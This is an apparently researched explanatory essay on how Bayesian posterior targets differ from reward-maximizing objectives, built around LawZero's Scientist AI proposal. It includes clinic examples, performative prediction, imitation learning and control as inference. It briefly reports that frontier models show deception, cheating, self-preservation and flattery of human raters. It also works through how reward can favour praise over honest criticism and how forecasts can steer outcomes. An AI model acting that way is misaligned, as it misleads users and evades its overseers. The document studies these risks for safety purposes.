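# How Bayesian posterior targets and reward-maximizing objectives differ in their dependence on consequences

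## What do a Bayesian posterior and an optimal policy each depend on?

Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning are both mathematical accounts of learning from experience. Bayesian inference uses data to revise beliefs expressed as probabilities, and the revised probabilities are called the posterior. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability of each action) to every situation. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward on average.

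A prior, a model and data already collected determine a Bayesian posterior, while the optimal policy also depends on how the world reacts to what the policy does. Machines trained toward either target may look much alike from outside, since each takes in a situation and outputs a number or some words. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, are basing a proposal for safe AI on the difference between the two targets. They argue that a machine that only predicts, and is never trained on the effects of its predictions, should not pick up goals about those effects.

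### From ten records to a forecast

Suppose a clinic holds records of ten patients with the same illness, seven of whom recovered. How likely is the next patient to recover?

A Bayesian begins with a model, here the assumption that every patient recovers independently with the same unknown chance θ. The prior states how plausible each value of θ is before anyone looks at the records. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 alike. The likelihood is the probability of the records if θ had a given value. For these ten it is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, with one factor of θ for each recovery and one factor of 1 − θ for each patient who did not recover. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

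posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) ÷ probability of the records

A recovery rate of 70% makes these ten records about thirty times as probable as a rate of 30% does, so the update gives it about thirty times the weight. Averaging θ over the whole posterior gives the chance that the next patient recovers, (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 67%. This is slightly below the raw 7/10 because a uniform prior has the same effect as one extra recovery and one extra failure. Ten records still leave a lot of uncertainty, with 95% of the posterior's weight on recovery rates between about 39% and 89%.

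To train a machine to give such answers, engineers need a penalty for bad forecasts, and a common choice is log loss. If the forecast gave probability q to recovery, the loss is −ln q if the patient recovers and −ln(1 − q) otherwise. The log score is the same quantity without the minus sign. A forecast of 90% has a loss of 0.11 if the patient recovers but 2.30 if not.

Under log loss, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes, as long as the forecast has no effect on the patient. If the chance of recovery is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting its slope with respect to q to zero gives the minimum at q = p. With p = 8/12, the expected loss is 0.64 for a forecast of 67%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.84 for 90%. These expected losses are averages over the posterior. A machine that minimized log loss on the ten records alone would ignore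 the prior and answer 7/10. Posterior matching means training a model so that its answers approach the posterior, in this case 8/12.

### Where the world's reaction comes in

Reinforcement learning needs a different vocabulary. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the agent. The policy picks an action, the environment responds with a new observation, the policy picks again, and so on. A reward function attaches a number to each step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats this reward signal as the definition of the agent's goal. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with a discount on later ones, and the expected return is its average over everything that might happen. In Murphy's notation, the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ is

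V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where s stands for states and a for actions. The optimal policy is the π that makes this number largest.

The expectation E averages return over possible histories, so it depends on the probability of each history. That probability is the product of the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability of each response to the actions so far. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes this explicit by listing the environment's transition rule beside the policy as a condition of the expectation. If the environment responded differently, the same policy might earn a different return, so a different policy might be optimal.

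This holds whether or not the agent has a model of its environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes such a model as an optional part of reinforcement learning. Some algorithms build one and plan with it, while others find good policies by trial and error alone. An agent that learns by trial and error may have no explicit representation of nurses or patients, but its best policy still depends on what the nurses do.

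### The same records in two clinics

In the next example, a computer in clinics A and B can affect a patient's recovery by announcing "high risk", which triggers nurse visits. More patients recover in clinic A because the nurses catch complications early, but fewer recover in clinic B because the visits spread an infection between patients. Both clinics have identical records from before the computer arrived, in which seven in ten patients recovered. The true rates below are invented for illustration.

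| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | 7 recoveries in 10 | 7 recoveries in 10 |
| Posterior chance of recovery with no announcement | 8/12 | 8/12 |
| True recovery rate with no announcement | 65% | 65% |
| True recovery rate after an announcement | 80% | 50% |
| Policy that earns the most reward, at one point per recovery | Announce | Stay silent |

The posterior is the same in both clinics because its inputs are the same, but the best policy is to announce "high risk" in clinic A and stay silent in clinic B. Announcing earns 0.80 points per patient in clinic A, against 0.65 for silence, but only 0.50 in clinic B. If engineers trained the same program by trial and error in each clinic, with a point for every recovery, successful training would produce these opposite policies. Nobody could learn much about a patient from the words "high risk" in either clinic. The program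 in clinic A would produce them because of what the nurses do next.

A training target is consequence-independent if its optimum stays the same when only the environment response (how later states of the world depend on what the system outputs) changes, with the data and the model held fixed. This is true of the posterior from the ten records but not of the recovery-maximizing policy.

A posterior that does not depend on consequences can be inaccurate about them. Suppose we want the chance of recovery if the computer announces "high risk". Statisticians write this as a probability given do(announce), where do(·) marks an intervention. Someone sets the variable from outside, so its value carries no information about its usual causes. (Without that condition, if a hospital had made the announcement only for its sickest patients, announcements would seem to go with death in its records.) The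 ten records contain no announcements. With a separate uniform prior for the recovery rate after a visit, the posterior answer is 1/2 in both clinics, which is correct in clinic B by luck and badly wrong in clinic A. The posterior cannot reflect a difference between the clinics until data about it arrive, and then the data are no longer fixed.

### Beliefs about consequences and preferences among them

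A posterior can include beliefs about consequences. Suppose we add ten reliable records of nurse visits from clinic A, nine of them recoveries. The predicted chance of recovery for an announced patient becomes 10/12, or 83%, against 67% for a patient left alone. The posterior now includes a belief about what announcements do. But Bayes' rule doesn't make the gap between 83% and 67% a reason to announce. That requires a further rule, such as "output whatever leads to more recoveries", and a person who wanted fewer recoveries could use the same two numbers just as well.

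Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They allow training that teaches a predictor to answer questions about consequences, including harmful ones and the effects of releasing its own answers. They exclude training that selects a predictor because its answers would cause or prevent some outcome.

The test captures much of this distinction, but it misses some systems that choose their output for the sake of an outcome. Suppose a planner holds fixed beliefs about nurse visits and always outputs whatever would yield the most recoveries if those beliefs were true. It passes the test because its output stays the same when it moves from clinic A to clinic B without new data. The difference from a posterior appears only if we change what the planner believes announcements do. The planner then switches from announcing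 to silence, while a posterior would only give a different estimate of what announcements do. Bengio and colleagues' rule is broader than the test here, because it bars training signals based on predicted or desired consequences as well as realized ones.

An objective can be independent of consequences and still make forecasts wrong in a chosen direction. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast a chess engine, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained on log likelihood, which in their view has no goal. But they add that a classifier with double the weight on one class does have a preference. In the clinic example, doubling the log loss on patients who recover would move the best forecast from 67% to 80% in both clinic A and clinic B.

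### Who builds a safety argument on this

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio raises a concern about how companies now train their most capable systems. Such a system first learns to imitate human writing, then goes through reinforcement learning, which makes behavior judged good more likely and behavior judged bad less likely. After training, the system still behaves as if rewards were coming. It selects actions by their effects, often to serve goals that nobody wrote down. Flattery is a familiar example, because human raters tend to score pleasing text above true text and the system learns from their scores.

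LawZero launched in June 2025 in response to such evidence. Bengio's announcement, quoted in Fortune (2025), listed deception, cheating and self-preservation among the behaviors appearing in frontier models. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to CAD $300 million to the organization's work, according to LawZero (2026).

LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that takes in a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. The training target has the same form as the 8/12 in the clinic, a prior updated on a fixed set of data, but the statements can be anything people can express in language, mathematics or code. Most text enters the data as a record that a certain source said something, which leaves open whether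 the claim is true. The predictor can therefore learn that somebody wrote a flat-earth pamphlet without learning to assert that the earth is flat. Separate code around the predictor withholds an answer when the predictor's estimate of the added risk of harm is too high.

In outline, the safety argument is that pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated outputs, which a randomly initialized network is very unlikely to produce by accident. Training could produce that coordination if it rewarded outcomes, but LawZero's training is meant not to. A formal version of this condition, consequence-invariance, requires symmetry under certain relabelings of the future. The target posterior also doesn't depend on how desirable outcomes are. The remaining risk is that training produces a dangerous network before it reaches that posterior, and Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on this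 risk under stated assumptions.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The posterior may be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad, and people may misuse an honest predictor. The paper lists requirements for the step that sorts raw text into facts and attributed claims, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm. A disinterested predictor also doesn't guarantee that the whole system is disinterested. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the predictor as a non-agentic foundation on which the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent.

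The difference between the two targets may not be what makes a predictor non-agentic, where "agentic" means choosing outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. The planner with fixed beliefs is agentic even though its output does not depend on the true response. The difference can also fail in use. The ten records came from a time before the computer could announce anything. Once it can, the eleventh patient in clinic A may recover because of a nurse visit that the computer triggered. That recovery may go into the next set of training data, or lead the clinic to keep this version of the program and discard another.

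## Does learning from data shaped by one's own choices separate reinforcement learning from prediction?

Learning from data shaped by one's own choices does not separate reinforcement learning from prediction. Some programs shape their own training data and still have an optimum that ignores consequences, and some reinforcement learners have no influence on their data. The distinction does describe the usual case, in which a reinforcement learner learns from events that its own actions helped to cause, while a predictor learns from records that would have been the same without it. It is also appealing partly because engineers can check where their data came from.

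### The data that a deployed model brings about

A prediction is performative if releasing it changes the probability of the event predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A forecast that a patient will probably return after discharge may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A forecast that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies.

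Researchers describe such cases with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that arises once somebody deploys a model with parameters θ. Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, not for the clinic's recovery rate. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, assumes that this map is constant, so the same data would arrive whatever the parameters were. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing a model when the map is not constant is already a simple reinforcement learning problem. The action is to deploy a model, the environment responds with a new distribution, and the model's loss on that distribution serves as the reward signal.

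### Two ways to lower a loss

Suppose we want the lowest average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. If p_θ(z) is the probability of a record z under D(θ), that average is

L(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) × loss(z; θ)

summed over all possible records. The parameters appear twice, so changing them can lower the average by giving better answers on the same records or by making different records arrive. The product rule separates the two effects:

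∇L(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) × ∇loss(z; θ) + Σ loss(z; θ) × ∇p_θ(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the slope with respect to each parameter, which training follows downhill. Since ∇p_θ(z) equals p_θ(z) × ∇log p_θ(z), both sums are averages over records, which makes it possible to estimate them from samples. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) goes through these steps and arrives at

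∇L(θ) = E[∇loss(z; θ)] + E[loss(z; θ) × ∇log p_θ(z)]

where E is the average over records from D(θ). The left-hand average is the ordinary supervised gradient. The right-hand average is the steering term, and following it downhill makes high-loss records rarer.

In supervised learning, the steering term is zero because the probabilities of the records do not depend on the parameters. In REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, the supervised gradient is zero because the loss is the negative return, and the return from a given history does not depend on the parameters.

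The two clinics show the steering term at work. Suppose the program announces "high risk" with probability a and earns a point for each recovery. A record consists of an action and an outcome. Its probability is the program's probability of the action, times the world's probability of the outcome after that action. Only the program's part contains a, so the slope of log p is 1/a for an announcement and −1/(1 − a) for silence. In clinic A, the average of reward times slope is

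a × 0.80 × 1/a − (1 − a) × 0.65 × 1/(1 − a) = 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15

so training makes announcements more common. In clinic B the result is 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15, and training makes them rarer. The nurses' reaction enters through the recoveries that follow each action.

When forecasts influence events, the gradient has both terms. If nurses visit patients whose published forecasts of recovery are low, the supervised gradient moves each forecast toward the recovery rate in the data, while the steering term moves forecasts toward values that make outcomes easier to predict. Engineers who retrain on each new batch of data follow only the supervised gradient.

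### Why an imitator's mistakes compound

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert. In its simplest version, behavior cloning, the program learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, using only the supervised gradient. But once the program starts to act, its actions determine which situations it encounters next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used a car racing game as one of their tests in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a human driver stays on the road, the recordings don't show how to get back onto it, so a program that drifts off has nothing to copy. The paper cites an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that if the program errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

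*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives how a program's expected loss grows with the length of its task, T. If the program has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over t gives an expected loss that grows roughly with the square of T while mistakes are rare. With one mistake per thousand steps, the program loses on average about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 of a 200-step task. If its mistakes didn't affect later situations, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2.

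DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, lets the program make its mistakes during training. In each round, the program acts, the expert supplies the correct action for every situation it reached, and engineers retrain it on everything collected so far. The extra loss is now at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate on the collected situations and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows at most in proportion to T. When one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

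Later work found that plain cloning is often less fragile than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that error can also grow linearly for cloning with log loss. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the program can represent the expert's policy and uses one set of parameters for all steps. The assumption about representation seems to matter in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of tasks from 50 to 450 steps and found that error rose strongly with length for cloning and less for DAgger. The experiments suggest that this was due more to programs being unable to represent the expert than to a shortage of data.

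DAgger's training data depend on the program's own policy, but its target does not. In every situation the right answer is the expert's action, wherever that action leads. If the program can copy the expert perfectly, its optimum is the same in any environment. Otherwise, the environment still affects which mistakes the program makes, because it changes which situations are most common in the training data.

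Ross and colleagues, however, state their goal as the lowest loss on the situations that the program itself visits, and a program could lower that loss by steering toward situations where the expert is easy to copy. DAgger's training does not reward this, because each round fits a fixed collection of data. But the standard procedure ends by selecting the best program from all the rounds. If engineers judge each program on the situations it brought about, they may favor one that reached easier situations. Ross and colleagues note that choosing a program from a random round carries the same guarantee.

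### When a student writes the text and a teacher marks it

Developers now train many language models in a similar way. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a fixed teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in the student's text. The student therefore determines where the teacher gives supervision, while the teacher's probabilities are the training targets (*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). Training reduces the KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

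This can look like pure reinforcement learning, since *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) writes the update as REINFORCE, with a reward for each token equal to the teacher's log probability minus the student's. But *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual update is not the full gradient of the loss on whole answers. The usual update credits each token only with agreement between student and teacher at that point, so it in effect treats the text the student has reached as fixed. The full gradient would also credit a token for leading to text on which they agree.

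A student that can match its teacher has the same optimum with or without the missing part, because the total divergence over an answer is never negative and is zero when their probabilities are equal. For a weaker student, the missing part can change the optimum. Some loss always remains, and under the full gradient the student could reduce it by producing text for which its probabilities are more easily matched to the teacher's.

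Students end up in such text even under the usual update. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, found long stretches of very low divergence in more than 60% of the answers they sampled. Some were harmless, but in others the student had started repeating itself or building on an early error, and the teacher, given the same text, assigned high probability to more of the same. Cutting answers off when a long stretch began reduced their average length from 1,480 tokens to 596 and raised average accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 31.1%.

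Zhang and colleagues traced a similar collapse to the student and teacher using different tokens to end an answer. Training made the student's own end token less likely without teaching it to use the teacher's, so its answers ran on into repetition. The training gave the student no credit for reaching text where it agreed with the teacher, although its behavior could suggest that it had learned to seek such agreement.

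### Forecasters trained by reinforcement learning

In other work, a language model reads a question about a future event, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. Once the outcome is known, it receives a reward, and a policy gradient makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning by any ordinary definition. Does the optimum of this training depend on consequences?

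Suppose the reward is the log score. A record now consists of a forecast q and an outcome, and only the forecast's probability depends on the model's parameters. If the forecast cannot affect the event, the expected reward is the clinic's expected log loss with the sign reversed, so the best policy is to report the event's true probability, as in supervised training. The whole gradient has the form of a steering term, but it can change only which forecasts the model makes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, likewise note that maximizing this reward in expectation amounts to maximizing the likelihood of the outcomes. They stress that the training method differs, because it uses sampled chains of reasoning and does not differentiate the likelihood directly.

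Their design prevented the model's forecasts from influencing the events. They trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions whose outcomes were already settled, and showed it only news from before each forecast date. On 293 new questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training.

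Other groups use the Brier score as the reward, which also makes honest forecasts optimal. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training a model on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where constant forecasts of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of the best frontier model in the comparison. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded above and below. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and additional generated questions. Averaging seven of its forecasts gave a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared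 with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

Training can miss the optimum for reasons unrelated to consequences. GRPO, a popular algorithm, compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting their average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% when the division was removed.

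In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that subtracting the average reward does not change the target, but dividing by the spread can. Their formula for the new target divides the true probability of each outcome by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a patient has a 67% chance of recovery and the model's forecasts are all close to 67%. Under the log score, rewards are then half as spread out when the patient recovers as when the patient does not. Dividing by the spread is therefore equivalent to doubling the log loss on recoveries, which moves the target to 80%. Once the forecasts are near 80%, the same calculation gives a target of 89%, and further repetitions move the target toward certainty.

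Forecasters that search for their own evidence are a mixed case. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events, with several forecast dates for each, and let it choose what to search for and read. The best forecast is the posterior given whatever evidence the model finds, but the best search depends on what the search engine will return. Training therefore rewards searches for their consequences and forecasts for their accuracy. It lowered the Brier score (summed over all possible answers) from 0.731 to 0.626. When given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Articles that the trained model had found improved various models' scores by 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain seems to have come from better reading and reporting.

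Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also found that training changed how a model searches. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast, while calibration improved by 30–40%. Choosing a search for the evidence it will return is slightly agentic, even if the final forecast has no effect on the event.

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions, with rewards that arrive after the events resolve. If people saw those forecasts and acted on them, the probability of the outcome would depend on the forecast q, and the same code would start to reward influence over events.

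### Learning a policy from a fixed log

The proposed test would wrongly classify offline reinforcement learning as prediction, because it learns a policy from a fixed log of someone else's actions and takes no actions during training. Suppose staff at a clinic flipped a coin for each of twenty patients to decide whether to announce "high risk". Seven of the ten patients without an announcement recovered. The table shows what three programs would learn from the log, depending on how many of the ten patients with an announcement recovered.

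| Program | Nine of ten recovered | Three of ten recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor (uniform priors) | 83% with an announcement, 67% without | 33% with an announcement, 67% without |
| Behavior cloning | Announce half the time | Announce half the time |
| Offline reinforcement learning, one point per recovery | Always announce | Never announce |

None of these programs influenced the log. The behavior cloner ignores recoveries and copies the coin's choices. Recoveries do affect the predictor's estimate and the reinforcement learner's actions, since the reinforcement learner ranks actions by the outcomes it estimates from the log. In longer tasks, it ranks them by the expected sum of all later rewards, also estimated from the log.

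Like the planner with fixed beliefs, the offline learner depends on the nurses' modelled response, not their true one. If engineers trained it on a log from clinic A and moved it to clinic B, it would keep announcing, but a program that learned by acting in clinic B would learn to stay silent.

### What training gives credit for

Policy-dependent data are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an optimum that depends on consequences. Offline reinforcement learning has such an optimum without them. DAgger and on-policy distillation learn from situations that the program itself brought about, and their optimum ignores consequences as long as the program can match its expert or teacher. (GFlowNets, which learn from their own samples to match a fixed distribution, are another example.)

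The distinction depends on whether training credits an output for its consequences, either in the world or in a model of the world, rather than on where the data came from. If an engineer added the missing part of the gradient to on-policy distillation, the student would still write the same kind of text for the same teacher, but a weak student would now also earn credit for steering the text toward places where the teacher is easy to match.

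## Can reward maximization be rewritten as matching a posterior?

Maximizing reward with a penalty for straying from a prior is mathematically equivalent to matching a posterior, with the reward replacing the evidence. Control as inference is the general name for rewriting the choice of rewarding actions as a posterior given success. This equivalence makes it hard to recognize a goal-free predictor by the form of its training target, because an agent's target can have the same form.

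### One choice

Engineers who fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability of an answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and π(y) its probability after training. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ p)

The KL divergence here is Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y)), and β sets the price of drifting. Putting both terms under one logarithm gives

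J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) ÷ (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The weights p(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution π*:

π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

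Suppose a language model responds to business plans with criticism 80% of the time and praise 20% of the time, and raters give 1 point for praise and 0 for criticism. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 for criticism and 0.2 × e² = 1.478 for praise. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.351 and 0.649, so the best policy praises about two plans in three. Its score J is 0.41, compared with about 0.20 for either leaving the model unchanged or praising every plan.

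We can read exp(r/β) as a probability of success only if it is at most 1. Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between likelihoods, so we can subtract the highest reward from every reward without changing the posterior. Criticism then succeeds with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and praise with probability 1.

A doctor might do the same calculation. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain cough have a common illness and 20% have a rare one, and a test comes back positive for 13.5% of the first group and everyone in the second. After a positive test, the probability of the common illness is 0.351 and the probability of the rare one is 0.649. The doctor has seen a test result, but nobody has seen the language model succeed at anything, and praise has a high "likelihood" only because raters like it.

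Lowering β to 0.1 raises the share of praise to 99.98%. With no penalty, the best policy praises every plan, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They say it would happen even with a perfect reward function, since putting any probability on a less-than-best answer lowers the expected reward. They also note that other methods fine-tune language models successfully by reducing a divergence that has no equivalent in reinforcement learning, so they conclude that reducing the divergence explains why the usual recipe works and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it.

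That explains well why the penalty keeps a model's writing varied, but it leaves open what the reward measures, which matters a great deal. One of their examples is a dialogue system that must never swear. Its target gives zero probability to any text with a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same. The likelihood here depends on a property of the text that anyone could check without releasing it. In the business-plan example, the likelihood instead represents a reader's reaction.

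Real fine-tuned models may also match the formula only loosely. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why average reward in the experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

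### Many choices in a row

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a posterior over whole histories. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, builds one by adding an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step. This optimality variable is "yes" with probability exp(r), where r is the reward at that step, shifted so that it is never above zero. The method assumes that every one of these variables came out "yes" and uses Bayes' rule to infer the actions. Multiplying exponentials adds the rewards, so

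P(history given success) ∝ P(history) × exp(total reward)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The policy comes from working backward from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the log probability of success from state s onward after action a, and V(s) the same quantity before the agent has chosen. If every action has only one possible result, s′, then up to a constant

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

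and the policy chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). This is a soft version of the Bellman equation, the standard recipe for finding optimal policies. The ordinary version has the largest Q in place of the log of the sum.

For example, suppose the left door leads to a room with a choice between prizes worth 1 and 0, and the right door leads to a room with two prizes worth 0.6 each. The soft value of the left room is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313, and that of the right room is log(2e^0.6) = 1.293. The soft policy therefore goes left only 50.5% of the time, while an ordinary maximizer always goes left and takes the 1. Dividing the rewards by a temperature of 0.1 makes the soft policy go left 96% of the time. The temperature has the same role as β had in the one-step case.

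The soft policy maximizes reward plus entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, so this approach is also called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. As the temperature approaches zero, the objective becomes ordinary reward maximization.

### A gamble that the posterior likes too much

The equivalence breaks down when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.3 on average. With a temperature of 1 and a uniform prior over the two actions, conditioning on success gives them the weights

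sure reward: e¹ = 2.718

gamble: 0.9 × e⁰ + 0.1 × e³ = 2.909

so the posterior probability of the gamble is 2.909/5.627 = 0.517. This posterior favors the gamble, although the gamble is worth less than a third as much.

This is valid as inference. If people chose between the two options at random and we looked only at the successes, slightly more than half would be gamblers, and 69% of those gamblers would have won their gamble. Using the posterior as a policy is a mistake, because the agent will win only 10% of its gambles.

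Levine traces the problem to conditioning on success, which changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of the actions, as if the agent could influence its luck. The remedy is to hold the environment's true probabilities fixed and let only the policy vary. In the soft Bellman equation, this replaces r + log E[exp V(s′)] with r + E[V(s′)], where E averages over the next state s′. The gamble's weight becomes e^0.3 = 1.350, and the agent takes it with probability 1.350/4.068 = 0.332.

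| Temperature | Chance of gambling, conditioning on success | Chance of gambling, environment held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.057 |

With the environment held fixed, lowering the temperature brings the soft policy closer to the policy with the highest average reward. But it makes the uncorrected posterior approach certainty about the wrong action.

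The corrected policy still comes from approximate Bayesian inference, specifically variational inference, which searches a restricted family of distributions for the closest match to a posterior. But the restriction has to come from outside Bayes' rule. It encodes which variables the agent controls, much as do(·) does.

The same restriction limits when the one-step proof applies to agents. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the equivalence for whole trajectories, where the target is a trajectory's old probability times exp(reward/β). The proof works if training can make the new distribution of trajectories match the target. In a random environment, training usually can't do this, because the policy would also have to change how often the gamble pays.

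Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found that researchers had used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Some found the single most probable history, and others the best sequence of actions to commit to in advance. These give the right plan in a deterministic environment but fall short in a random one, where a good plan has to react to events. The paper proves that planning is a distinct type of inference, with its own weighting of the uncertainty in actions and outcomes.

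On 5,000 small, randomly generated problems, their approximate planning method outperformed the usual types of inference when outcomes were highly random, but did worse than some of them when outcomes were nearly certain. In another test, the agent could accept a penalty to change its environment so that it had to react less. The planning method left the environment unchanged and earned a reward of 1, while a competing method that planned a fixed sequence of actions accepted the penalty and earned 0.33.

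### Actions that might be best

Even in a problem with no further chance events, the "posterior" over actions is generally not the probability that each action is best. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with a problem in which the agent knows the reward of every action but one. Of 101 actions, one always gives a reward of 1, 99 always give 0.999, and the last always gives either 2 or −2, with equal prior probability. If the agent will play many rounds, it should try the unknown action immediately, because a single try reveals its reward and there is a 50% chance that it is the best action.

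Control as inference, as usually implemented, exponentiates each action's average reward to set how often the agent chooses it. The unknown action has an average reward of 0, so the agent chooses it about 0.4% of the time at a temperature of 1, and less often at lower temperatures. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the answer from the start. The best strategy has a regret of 1.5, averaged over the two possibilities. For the usual version of control as inference, regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

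They found the same weakness in DeepSea, a grid in which each step to the right carries a small penalty and the only large reward lies at the end of an unbroken run of such steps. The usual method scaled badly as the grid grew, while K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well. K-learning, their modified version of control as inference, adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is best, given the data so far. They acknowledge that the usual methods work very well when exploration is not the difficulty.

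Thompson sampling is hard to reconcile with any rule that equates posterior matching with having no goals. Its probabilities are a true Bayesian posterior, based on real data and without exponentiated rewards. But they are the probabilities that each action yields the most reward, and the agent acts on each sample it draws, so Thompson sampling is still a method for earning reward.

### GFlowNets

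Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio helped invent, make the overlap especially clear. A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule piece by piece, and training makes its probability of producing object x proportional to a reward R(x). The trained network samples from a Bayesian posterior if R(x) is a prior times the likelihood of some data, and it mostly produces useful molecules if R(x) is a molecule's predicted usefulness.

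This closely resembles maximum entropy reinforcement learning with log R(x) as the reward, except that the latter favors objects that can be built in more ways. Suppose two finished molecules, AA and AB, both have R = 1. The network can build AB by adding A and then B, or B and then A, but it can build AA in only one way. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning weights the three paths equally, so it produces AB two-thirds of the time instead of half. Earlier work had therefore concluded that the two methods agree only when each object has a single path.

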